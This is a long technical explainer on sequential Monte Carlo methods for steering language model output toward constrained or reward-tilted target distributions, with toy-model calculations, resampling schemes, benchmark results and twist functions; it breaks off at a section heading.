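# Steering language models with sequential Monte Carlo: how it works, how it fails, and what that means for safety filtering

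## Conditioning a language model's output, and why exact sampling is hard

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of sampling algorithms long used for problems such as estimating a robot's position from noisy sensors. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to control what a large language model writes. A developer may want output that is valid code, uses only short words, or would pass a safety classifier. Prompting alone often fails to achieve this, and retraining is expensive. Without changing the model, SMC grows many partial texts in parallel, scores them as they grow, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. The result approximates a particular probability distribution over texts, and most of the method's failures are departures from that distribution.

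### The target distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text x of T tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

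The unmodified model, or base model, is therefore a distribution p over complete texts. (The prompt stays fixed throughout and drops out of the notation.)

A potential φ expresses what the developer wants. It gives each complete text a score of zero or more. For a hard constraint, φ(x) is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. Reweighting the base model by the potential gives the target distribution, here in the notation of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*:

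σ(x) = p(x)φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p(x)φ(x)

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the average potential of a text sampled from the base model, so for a hard constraint it is the probability that such a sample satisfies the constraint. With a hard constraint, σ is the base model conditioned on that constraint, so invalid texts get probability zero and valid texts keep their probabilities relative to one another. In Bayesian terms, p is the prior, φ is the likelihood and σ is the posterior. Potentials can also be multiplied together. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to combine different kinds of signals in one target, such as a grammar check and the result of running partial code on a test case.

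Where the developer has a graded reward r(x) and no sharp constraint, the usual choice is the exponential tilt φ(x) = exp(βr(x)). The number β sets the strength. At β = 0 the target is the base model, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by e^β. The exponential form has a justification, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, restate with a short proof: the tilted distribution is the only one that maximises

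(expected reward) − (1/β) · KL(μ‖p)

over all distributions μ, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far μ has moved from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of fine-tuning chatbots, has the same objective. Fine-tuning and SMC can thus aim at one and the same σ, the first by changing the model's weights and the second by changing how one samples from it.

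### Why sample, and not take the best-scoring text

If φ measures quality, one reason to sample from σ rather than search for the highest-scoring text is to preserve variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that pure reward maximisation puts all probability on a single text, or on a handful that tie. They argue that this is undesirable even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the model loses its variety and any usable measure of its own uncertainty. Variety is also directly useful to software testers, who want many different valid inputs that might crash a program, and to chemists searching for molecules, who want many different candidates.

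Searching for the most probable text instead of the highest-scoring one has a different problem, because the single most probable text can be quite untypical of what the model writes. Lew and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The Fed says", for which a thorough search returned the one-word completion "no". The model gives that completion a log probability of −11.74, or roughly one chance in 125,000. Every individual long completion is even less probable, because the long completions split their large total probability among an enormous number of variants.

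The reward can also be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied best-of-N, which draws N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a text that the reward model overrates. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the useful distance from the base model, measured in KL, grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve.

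The tilt limits this damage without removing it, as a small example from Dandapanthula and colleagues makes plain. A base model writes a bad output with probability ε, and a faulty reward scores bad outputs γ higher than good ones. On ordinary samples the fault hardly shows, since bad outputs hardly occur. After the tilt their probability is

εe^(βγ) / (1 − ε + εe^(βγ))

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, a mild tilt of β = 2 raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 0.7%, and β = 10 raises it to 96%. Improving the sampler cannot help, because the target σ itself gives bad outputs this much probability. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that choosing a target and sampling from it are separate problems, and that either can fail on its own.

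### Rejection sampling and a toy model

The simplest way to sample from σ under a hard constraint is to draw complete texts from the base model and discard those that violate the constraint. This is called rejection sampling, and the accepted texts follow σ exactly. It doesn't require knowing Z, but it takes 1/Z draws on average to get one accepted text.

A toy model shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. After A, the rest of the text satisfies the constraint with probability 0.1. After B, it does so with probability 0.9. Then

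Z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and rejection sampling needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, draws per accepted text. The two routes contribute 0.09 each, so under the target the first token is A or B with probability one half each. The base model prefers A nine to one, and conditioning on the constraint wipes that preference out entirely.

The figure of 5.6 is an average, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that no fixed number of draws guarantees a success. In the toy model, about one run in twenty still has no accepted text after 15 draws. Much the same method works for a graded potential φ that never exceeds a known maximum. The sampler accepts each text with probability φ(x) divided by that maximum, and the expected number of draws is the maximum divided by Z. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*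 (2025) used this method to draw exact samples of toxic stories, with a classifier's toxicity probability as the potential. The acceptance rate dropped substantially as the target moved toward stories that the base model rarely generates.

The number of draws that plain rejection sampling needs depends on the task. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) measured it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Valid SQL queries took an average of 2.06 draws each, while collecting 100 valid molecules of a specified chemical class took about 793 draws. When the model had to write XML files that followed a grammar not included in the prompt, 2,000 attempts produced fewer than 100 valid files. The paper puts acceptance below 1% in many structured domains.

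Parys and colleagues also show that exact sampling can take fewer draws than this. Their algorithm records every prefix that has turned out to be a dead end and subtracts its probability from later draws, so it never draws the same dead end twice. This reduced the number of draws to 183 for the molecules, 1.11 per SQL query, and 440 in total for the XML task, with the samples still following σ exactly. The method depends on a checker that can detect early when a prefix cannot lead to a valid text. If the constraint requires a certain token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of openings, and the saving largely disappears. The saving is smaller still with a potential that can score only finished texts.

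### Importance sampling

Rejection sampling draws from p and discards. One may also draw from some other distribution q, the proposal, chosen because it satisfies the constraint more often, and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw N complete texts from q.
2. Give each text the importance weight w(x) = p(x)φ(x) / q(x).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all N weights, and treat the results as probabilities over the N texts.

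Texts that q produces too seldom relative to σ get larger weights than texts it produces too often. The average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of Z. If q equaled σ, every weight would equal Z and no correction would be needed.

The weighted set converges to σ as N grows but is not exact for any finite N, which *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes as "consistent (but biased)". When N = 1, for example, the single weight is divided by itself to give one, so the output is just a draw from q. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, stress that q must also give some probability to every text that σ can produce. If q(x) = 0 for one of these texts, it never appears, however many samples are drawn.

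In the toy model, a proposal could pick A or B with probability one half each, as the target does, and let the base model write the rest. Half the draws would then satisfy the constraint, up from 18%, but the valid texts would no longer have equal weights. Those that begin with A would have weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and those that begin with B would have weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Only one draw in twenty would be a valid text beginning with A, yet these draws would have to represent half of the target's probability.

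### Measuring the distance from the target

Whether such a proposal is better than the base model depends on how we measure the gap between two distributions. Three measures are common in the literature on SMC for language models.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(σ, q) = ½ Σₓ |σ(x) − q(x)|

KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over texts from the first distribution, so that its value depends on the order:

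KL(σ‖q) = Σₓ σ(x) log(σ(x)/q(x)) and KL(q‖σ) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/σ(x))

Chi-squared divergence is the variance, under q, of the importance weights after division by Z:

χ²(σ‖q) = Σₓ σ(x)²/q(x) − 1

KL(σ‖q) is large when q gives far too little probability to texts that are likely under the target σ, while KL(q‖σ) is large when q often produces texts that are rare or impossible under σ. If either divergence is small, the total variation distance is also small, because Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL/2), with KL measured in natural logarithms.

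For the toy model, the distances between the target and the base model come out as follows, with natural logarithms.

| Measure | First token only | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| TV(σ, p) | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| KL(σ‖p) | 0.51 | 1.71 |
| KL(p‖σ) | 0.37 | infinite |
| χ²(σ‖p) | 1.78 | 4.56 |

KL(p‖σ) is infinite for whole texts because the base model can generate texts that the constraint forbids. The last entry, chi-squared, is 1/Z − 1 for any hard constraint, and it governs how many samples importance sampling needs. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that an estimate of any event's probability from N weighted samples has a mean squared error of at most (1 + χ²)/N, plus a term that shrinks faster. With the base model as proposal, the first term is 1/(ZN), so rare constraints require as many samples here as in rejection sampling.

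The half-and-half proposal also has a chi-squared divergence of 4.56 from the target over whole texts, because the few heavily weighted texts cancel the gain from the many valid ones. Getting the first token exactly right does not help in this case if the later tokens still come from the base model.

### Why the constraint cannot be imposed token by token

None of this would be necessary if we could draw each token directly from σ. Locally constrained decoding is a shortcut that forbids any next token that would immediately break the constraint and rescales the probabilities of the others. In the toy model, it changes nothing at the first step because both A and B can still lead to a valid text. Their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, when they should be 0.5 each.

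The correct rule needs the average potential over all the ways in which the base model might finish a prefix s, a quantity that the SMC literature calls the optimal twist:

ψ⋆(s) = the expected value of φ(x) when x begins with s and the base model writes the rest

The target's probability for a next token a after the prefix s is then

σ(a | s) = p(a | s) · ψ⋆(sa) / ψ⋆(s)

as Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, set out in more general form. In the toy model ψ⋆ is 0.18 before the first token, 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. For A the rule gives 0.9 × 0.1/0.18 = 0.5, which is right.

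Exact sampling is hard because there are too many possible continuations to sum over. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a prefix has about 10¹⁰² possible continuations of 20 tokens. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) observes that even a simple condition, such as "the sentence ends with the word dog", requires a sum over every sentence that ends that way.

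*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing the sum Z exactly is hard in general. The proof uses a model that writes m random bits, which serve as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. The model stops immediately if those values make the formula true, and otherwise adds one more token before stopping. If the text is required to be exactly m + 1 tokens long, counting the stop token, then Z is the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m, so computing Z also counts the solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, a problem for which no efficient general method is known. Searching for the single most probable text instead of sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty, because that problem is NP-hard by a similar construction.

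The chain rule of probability can hide this difficulty, because it splits every distribution, σ included, into next-token probabilities. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, stress that the existence of these probabilities doesn't tell us how hard they are to sample from. Their example is a text that consists of a large number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily produce such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but if it must write the number first and stores nothing except the text, it then has to factor the number.

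These are worst-case results about artificial models, and some cases are easy. Conditioning on a fixed opening takes no extra computation, since the model just continues from there. If the model's next-token probabilities depended only on a small, bounded summary of the past, as in a simple Markov chain, one could compute ψ⋆ exactly for any constraint that a finite-state machine can check. But a modern language model's next-token probabilities may depend on the entire prefix, and no such summary is available in general. A practical sampler therefore has to replace ψ⋆ with an estimate and use importance weights to correct for the estimate's errors.

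## The particle algorithm, step by step

SMC approximates the optimal twist with a twist function, ψ, and compensates for errors in ψ by growing N texts in parallel. The method comes from tracking problems, for which Gordon, Salmond and Smith published the bootstrap particle filter in 1993. In that filter, each particle is a guess at a hidden quantity, and each new measurement determines which guesses the filter copies and which it drops. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) credits Gordon, Salmond and Smith with first showing how much the copying step matters. In a language model, a particle is a partial text with a weight, and the twist function takes the place of the measurement.

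### One round of the loop

All N particles start as empty texts with weight 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. Extend: a particle whose text so far is s draws its next token a from the proposal q(a | s).
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by an incremental weight w, defined below.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make all the weights equal again.

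The algorithm doesn't need to resample after the last token. It then holds N finished, weighted texts, and to return a single text, it draws one with probability proportional to its weight.

The incremental weight comes from a chain of intermediate targets, one for each length. In the intermediate target for t tokens, a prefix s has a probability proportional to p(s)ψ(s), where p(s) is the chance that a text from the base model begins with s. Moving from one intermediate target to the next is an importance sampling problem of its own, with the weight

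w = p(sa)ψ(sa) / [p(s)ψ(s) · q(a | s)] = [p(a | s) / q(a | s)] · [ψ(sa) / ψ(s)]

The first factor corrects for drawing the token from q instead of p. The second rises when the new token makes the text look more promising. By convention, ψ is 1 for the empty text and equals the potential φ for a finished one. Multiplying the incremental weights of a whole text cancels every intermediate ψ and leaves the ordinary importance weight, p(x)φ(x)/q(x). The twist function therefore affects which prefixes survive but does not change the final target.

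*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* requires only that ψ be nonzero for every prefix that has an acceptable completion. Otherwise resampling would eliminate texts that belong to the target. Within that limit, ψ can be crude. To make a model use "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, the same paper scores unfinished sentences by searching for the word "enjoy", and parses the grammar only once the text is complete.

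Particles rarely all finish at the same step. When a particle draws the end-of-text marker, its text is complete, so its weight for that step uses φ in place of ψ(sa). After that, the particle is no longer extended and its incremental weight is 1, but it stays in the set, where resampling can still copy or drop it. The loop stops when every particle has finished.

The toy model from the previous section shows how the weights work. The base model starts with A nine times out of ten, but only a tenth of the continuations after A are valid, compared with nine tenths after B. Suppose the text is two tokens long, and the proposal draws the first token from the base model and allows only valid choices for the second. Every particle is then valid, and its weight is the share of probability that the base model gave to valid second tokens, which is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

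### When to resample

If the algorithm never resampled, the weights would become increasingly unequal as the factors multiplied, and most of the computation would go into texts with very little weight. But resampling adds randomness and discards texts. If ten particles have equal weights, redrawing them independently loses three or four on average, with no benefit.

Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

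ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The ESS equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. If nine of ten particles in the toy model start with A and one starts with B, the weights sum to 1.8 and their squares to 0.9, so the ESS is 3.6. GenLM Control, the software library behind *Grammar Control*, resamples by default when the ESS falls below half of N, so it would resample here. Each particle's weight accumulates between resamplings. After resampling, every particle receives the average weight of the old set, which leaves the total unchanged.

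A low ESS reliably indicates uneven weights, but a high ESS can occur even when the particles miss much of the target. In the toy model, all ten particles start with A about 35% of the time. Their weights are then equal, so the ESS is 10, the maximum, even though the particles miss half of the target.

How well the ESS threshold protects the result depends on whether the particles are used to estimate averages or to return a single text. For averages, *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (Huggins and Roy, 2015) cites an earlier result that if resampling keeps the ESS above a fraction ζ of N, the error bounds match those of a sampler that resamples at every step with ζN particles. For the distribution of a single returned text, the paper's own guarantees need a stricter measure, the total weight divided by the largest weight. In the example above, this measure is 2, while the ESS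 is 3.6.

### How to resample

The simplest scheme, multinomial resampling, makes N independent draws, while systematic resampling makes a single random draw. Systematic resampling lays the normalised weights end to end along a line of length 1, picks a random starting point in the first 1/N of the line, and takes N points from there, spaced 1/N apart. It copies a particle once for each point that lands in its stretch, so a particle whose expected number of copies is 2.3 gets two or three. In the toy example, the lone B particle holds half the total weight. Systematic resampling gives it exactly five of the ten places, while multinomial resampling gives it two or fewer about 5% of the time.

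Douc and colleagues prove that stratified and residual resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. Stratified resampling draws one independent point in each slice of length 1/N. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected number of copies, then draws the remaining copies at random. Systematic resampling usually performs about as well but has no such guarantee. In their counterexample, two kinds of particle alternate along the line and one kind holds 75% of the weight. The variance of that kind's share after systematic resampling is 0.0625 however large N is, compared with about 0.002 for multinomial resampling with 100 particles. Shuffling the particles before resampling removes the problem.

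*On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (2022) studies the case where each step changes the weights only slightly, as a single token often does. In the limit of very small steps, suitably modified systematic resampling has a lower overall resampling rate than stratified resampling.

### The estimate of Z

As a by-product the algorithm estimates the normalising constant Z. With resampling at every step, the estimate is the product over all T steps of the average incremental weight:

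Ẑ = ∏ₜ (1/N) Σᵢ wₜⁱ

where wₜⁱ is the incremental weight of particle i at step t. With a resampling threshold, one instead multiplies together the average accumulated weights at each resampling and at the end, as Zhao and colleagues spell out.

The average of Ẑ over many runs is exactly Z, for any number of particles and any permitted twist function. This is less obvious than it looks, because the factors depend on one another. The proof works by keeping accounts. Let each particle carry a mass, equal to 1/N at the start and multiplied by w at every step. The claim is that the expected total mass on any prefix s is p(s)ψ(s). Suppose that this holds for s. A particle there moves on to sa with probability q(a | s), and its mass changes by the factor w, so the expected mass that arrives at sa is

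p(s)ψ(s) · q(a | s) · w = p(sa)ψ(sa)

Resampling divides the total mass equally among the surviving particles. A particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight, so its expected mass stays the same. Once all texts are complete, the intermediate values of ψ have cancelled, and the expected mass on a text x is p(x)φ(x). The sum over all texts is Z.

*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) gives a full proof for multinomial resampling at every step and notes that it extends to low-variance schemes and resampling with a threshold. *Graphical model inference* (2019) proves the product formula for any resampling method that gives each particle the right number of copies on average.

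In the toy model with two particles, Ẑ is 0.1 if both start with A (81% of runs), 0.5 if exactly one does (18%) and 0.9 if neither does (1%). The average over runs is 0.18, the true value of Z, although no single run produces it.

### The text that the algorithm returns

The returned text is not exact in this way. In the same two-particle case, both particles start with A in 81% of runs, so the algorithm has to return a text that starts with A. In another 18% of runs, only one particle starts with A, and the algorithm picks it one time in ten. Overall, the returned text starts with A 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% under the target distribution.

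| Particles | Returned text starts with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 51% |
| Target | 50% |

Both results come from the same runs. The runs that found only A have a low Ẑ, and if we weighted each returned text by its run's Ẑ, texts starting with A would make up exactly half of the total. A user who takes one text from each run weights them all equally, which over-represents the runs that missed B.

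A better twist function would not reduce this bias, because even the exact ψ⋆ would leave the weights after the first token at one to nine and the percentages unchanged. Only more particles or a proposal that picks B more often can reduce it.

For longer texts, Huggins and Roy bound the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of the returned text by

βT / (ζN + βT)

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N². Here ζN is a floor under their stricter effective sample size, and β caps how much better the prospects of any one prefix can be than the average. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but keeping it fixed as texts get longer requires N to grow in proportion to T.

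The guarantee applies when the final choice is a random draw by weight. Some systems, including *Grammar Control*, instead return the particle with the highest weight. In the toy model, that rule would return a text starting with A 81% of the time with 2 particles, 35% with 10 and almost never with 100, so adding particles moves the probability below its target value and toward zero. The rule does no harm if the only aim is to satisfy the constraint, but the result is no longer a sample from σ.

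### Other methods that use N texts

Importance sampling without resampling is the same algorithm without step 3. It also converges to σ as N grows, but it continues every unpromising text to the end. *Grammar Control* gives an idea of the difference. With eight particles and a detailed prompt, SMC got a half-billion-parameter model to use the required grammar in 98% of cases. With only the final check and no scoring of unfinished text, the figure was 82% for eight texts and 91% for 32. Part of the gap arises because runs in which no text passed the check were scored as zero.

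As N grows, best-of-N converges to the highest-scoring text that the base model can write, however rare that text is under σ. With a pass-or-fail potential, best-of-N follows σ exactly whenever at least one text passes, because choosing at random among the passing texts amounts to rejection sampling.

Beam search looks most like SMC, since it also extends a set of prefixes and prunes them at each step. But it keeps the most probable prefixes, and with a wide enough beam it returns the most probable text, such as the one-word "no" after "The Fed says". Lew and colleagues point out that a narrow beam partly avoids such short texts only because it searches badly. More computation brings SMC closer to σ but makes beam search's output less typical of the model.

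These differences in the limit need not show up in benchmark scores. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, compared particle filtering, best-of-N and beam search on four sets of mathematics problems with two models. Particle filtering beat best-of-N in seven of the eight comparisons. Against beam search it won four, lost three and tied one. Each set had 128 problems, and no gap was larger than five problems. All three methods returned their highest-scoring answer, so the experiment compared them as search methods, not as samplers.

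### SMC steering and the LLaMPPL library

Lew and colleagues presented "SMC steering" together with LLaMPPL, a Python library. The user writes a short program that samples tokens and states conditions on them, and the library computes the weights. One of their examples forbids words of more than five letters after the prompt "The Fed says". Locally constrained decoding will write "infl", which breaks no rule yet but has no natural continuation. SMC can use the same blocking as its proposal. The weight at the next step is the total probability of the tokens that are still allowed, so a particle that wrote "infl" loses weight one token later, and resampling tends to remove it.

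They also changed the resampling step. Ordinary resampling fills the set with identical copies, which take places that different texts could fill. Their version first extends each unfinished particle K times and gives each extension 1/K of the parent's weight. A finished text isn't extended and keeps its whole weight. The method then cuts the larger set to N without copying anything. Every candidate above a certain weight survives with its weight unchanged. A draw much like systematic resampling fills the remaining places from the other candidates, and those drawn all receive the same weight. The estimate of Z remains unbiased.

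In a second example, prompt intersection, the goal is to generate a completion that is likely under both of two prompts. Lew and colleagues tested two proposals for the same target. One drew tokens using the first prompt and accounted for the second through the weights, while the other combined both prompts' probabilities at every token. They compared the proposals by the mean of log Ẑ, which cannot exceed log Z. The gap between that mean and log Z is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the sampler's output distribution to σ. The proposal that used both prompts had the higher mean.

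Researchers have since extended the approach to diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text in no fixed order rather than left to right. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) lists four such SMC methods from 2026.

### A reward-guided system without a trained twist

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network as the twist function, whereas *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does no training. Its system grows 16 particles in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions and 64 tokens for code. The proposal is the base model at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens. After each block, the system multiplies each particle's weight by a reward. For mathematics and science, the reward comes from a process reward model, which is trained to grade partial solutions. For code, it comes from running unit tests and checking the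 syntax. The system resamples when the ESS falls below a threshold.

Resampling leaves duplicates, and the system tries to improve those with low rewards. It writes a new version of the last block, then continues the old and new versions twice each to see how well they turn out. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the comparison. Like a twist function, these trial continuations, or rollouts, estimate the expected future reward.

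The table shows the share of problems solved with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. MATH500 has math problems, HumanEval has programming tasks, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC with rewards only | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| SMC with rollouts | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
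| Fine-tuning (GRPO) | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two SMC rows, which share a reward, a block size and a number of particles. Rollouts add 6 to 9 points. The lead over best-of-N is harder to interpret because Markovic-Voronov and colleagues took that row from earlier work, and in their own runs at varying budgets, best-of-N ranked texts by the base model's probability and never used the reward. On HumanEval, the reward and the final grading both run unit tests, so the SMC methods get a signal very close to the grade. The GRPO model was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics only.

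The system's weighting and rewriting steps have different target distributions, and it rewrites only particles with low rewards, so it is also not strictly a sampler for one σ. The convergence guarantee for SMC does not cover this combination. The scores are therefore evidence of good search, but they don't show how closely the outputs follow any target distribution.

### Computing cost

Running N particles requires generating about N times as many tokens as producing a single text, plus the computation needed to evaluate ψ. Much of this work can run in parallel, and some can be avoided. Resampled particles share their openings, so Lew and colleagues store the model's internal results for every prefix in a tree and process each shared prefix only once. They estimate that the total computation is about the same as for beam search.

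*Grammar Control* found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 particles wrote 60 words a minute, slower than the 70 to 90 a second-language learner reads, while the three smaller models stayed above 100. The Llama model's peak memory use rose from about 16 GiB with one particle to 39 GiB with 16 particles, on a graphics card with 40 GiB.

Rollouts use extra tokens, most of which the system throws away. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the HumanEval tasks. SMC with only rewards stopped improving after 16 particles, at 73%. The version with rollouts kept improving and reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem.

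## Twist functions, which score unfinished text

A potential that scores only finished texts gives SMC no information for comparing unfinished ones. Suppose the base model is the proposal and ψ stays at 1 until the last token. Every incremental weight is then 1 until the potential φ is applied at the end, so all particles keep equal weights, even those that have begun badly, and resampling midway copies and drops them at random. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), a paper on constrained decoding for diffusion models, gives this as the reason for twisted SMC, which uses twist functions to bring information about the end of the text into the earlier weights.

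### The optimal twist

In the intermediate targets of the previous section, a prefix s has a probability proportional to p(s)ψ(s). The best choice of ψ is the one that makes each intermediate target equal to the distribution of openings under σ. If we draw a whole text from σ and keep its first t tokens, we get the prefix s with probability

σ(s) = p(s)ψ⋆(s) / Z

where ψ⋆(s) is the expected potential when the base model completes s. This is why ψ⋆ is the optimal twist. It also satisfies a one-step recursion,

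ψ⋆(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) · ψ⋆(sa)

with ψ⋆(x) = φ(x) for a finished text. In the toy model, the recursion combines ψ⋆(A) = 0.1 and ψ⋆(B) = 0.9 into 0.18 for the empty text, which is Z.

Unrolling the recursion to the end of a long text would take as much work as computing Z, but we can use the recursion to test a candidate twist function locally. At any prefix, we can check whether the candidate satisfies the recursion with one sum over the vocabulary. If it doesn't, the candidate is wrong at that prefix or one token later. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) measures the quality of a reward model by the size of this failure, which it calls the Bellman error.

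Zhao and colleagues point out that only the ratios of ψ between prefixes of the same length matter. For example, doubling ψ for every ten-token prefix leaves the ten-token intermediate target unchanged. A twist function therefore doesn't have to predict the potential's absolute value, as long as it gets these ratios right.

### Building the twist into the proposal

So far the twist function has only weighted tokens that the proposal had already drawn. It can also choose them. Zhao and colleagues define the twist-induced proposal as

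q(a | s) = p(a | s)ψ(sa) / Σ_b p(b | s)ψ(sb)

If we put this into the formula for the incremental weight, the token a cancels:

w = Σ_b p(b | s)ψ(sb) / ψ(s)

The average of w over the next token equals this same number for every proposal. Under the twist-induced proposal, w always equals this average, so its variance over the next token is zero and no other proposal can make it lower.

With the optimal twist, the recursion makes the numerator equal to ψ⋆(s), so the weight is 1 at every step except the first, where it is Z because the algorithm sets ψ to 1 for the empty text. All particles therefore have the same weight at every step. When we multiply the token probabilities of a whole text, the intermediate values of ψ⋆ cancel and leave p(x)φ(x)/Z, which is σ(x). So one particle is enough for an exact sample, and resampling is unnecessary. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via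 Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same property for diffusion models.

In the toy model, the twist-induced proposal picks A half the time, as the target does. Ten particles with the base model as proposal returned a text starting with A 62% of the time, even with the exact ψ⋆. Using ψ⋆ in the proposal removes that bias with a single particle. If the twist function instead set ψ(A) to 0.3, the proposal would pick A 75% of the time. The next weight would then be 1/3 after A and 1 after B, which corrects the excess of A given enough particles.

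This proposal needs a value of ψ for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Zhao and colleagues use a network that outputs all these values in one pass. The last token is harder because φ may be a separate classifier that would have to run once for each candidate token. They choose that token with a learned stand-in for φ and run the real φ only on the finished texts, so the target stays the same. When a sampler resamples only occasionally, choosing each token by the one-step rule isn't optimal. The best proposal for a block of several tokens requires a sum over all possible blocks, which is rarely feasible.

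Zhao and colleagues tested how much the proposal matters by trying to sample toxic stories from a small story-writing model, counting only those that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and plain importance sampling from the base model generally found no such stories. SMC with the base model as proposal and a learned twist function came close to exact sampling, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal did as well with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and adding resampling neither helped nor hurt.

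### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has long used a quantity like ψ⋆, called a value function, which gives the expected future reward from a state when a given policy chooses the actions. If the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the policy is the base model and the reward is φ, received at the end, then the value function is ψ⋆. For a hard constraint, ψ⋆ is the probability that the base model will finish the text acceptably.

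The match is less direct when the potential is an exponential tilt, φ(x) = exp(βr(x)). The optimal twist is then the expected value of exp(βr), while a value model trained on the reward estimates the expected value of r. Exponentiating that estimate afterwards does not give the same thing. Suppose that one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 1 in 40% of completions and 0 in the rest. With β = 5:

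| | Steady prefix | Risky prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| exp(β × expected reward) | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Optimal twist, the expected exp(βr) | 12.2 | 60.0 |

A sampler that uses the expected reward would favour the steady prefix, although the target distribution gives the risky one almost five times as much probability when both are equally likely under the base model.

Zhao and colleagues explain the gap through the "soft" value function, (1/β) log ψ⋆(s). This is the highest average reward obtainable from s by steering the rest of the text, after subtracting a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model. The ordinary expected reward is the average when the base model writes the rest unaided. Steering can raise the risky prefix's 40% much higher, which is why the optimal twist is so large there. As β approaches zero, the penalty for steering grows without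 bound and the two quantities agree.

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues published in 2023, mixes the two. It trains a scorer to predict the expected reward from a prefix, then draws tokens in proportion to p(a | s) · exp(β × score). Zhao and colleagues object that choosing tokens this way does not evidently sample whole texts from any natural target distribution. However, the scorer does not depend on β, so a developer can change the steering strength without retraining, whereas a learned twist function for exp(βr) is tied to one value of β.

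### How to estimate or learn a twist function

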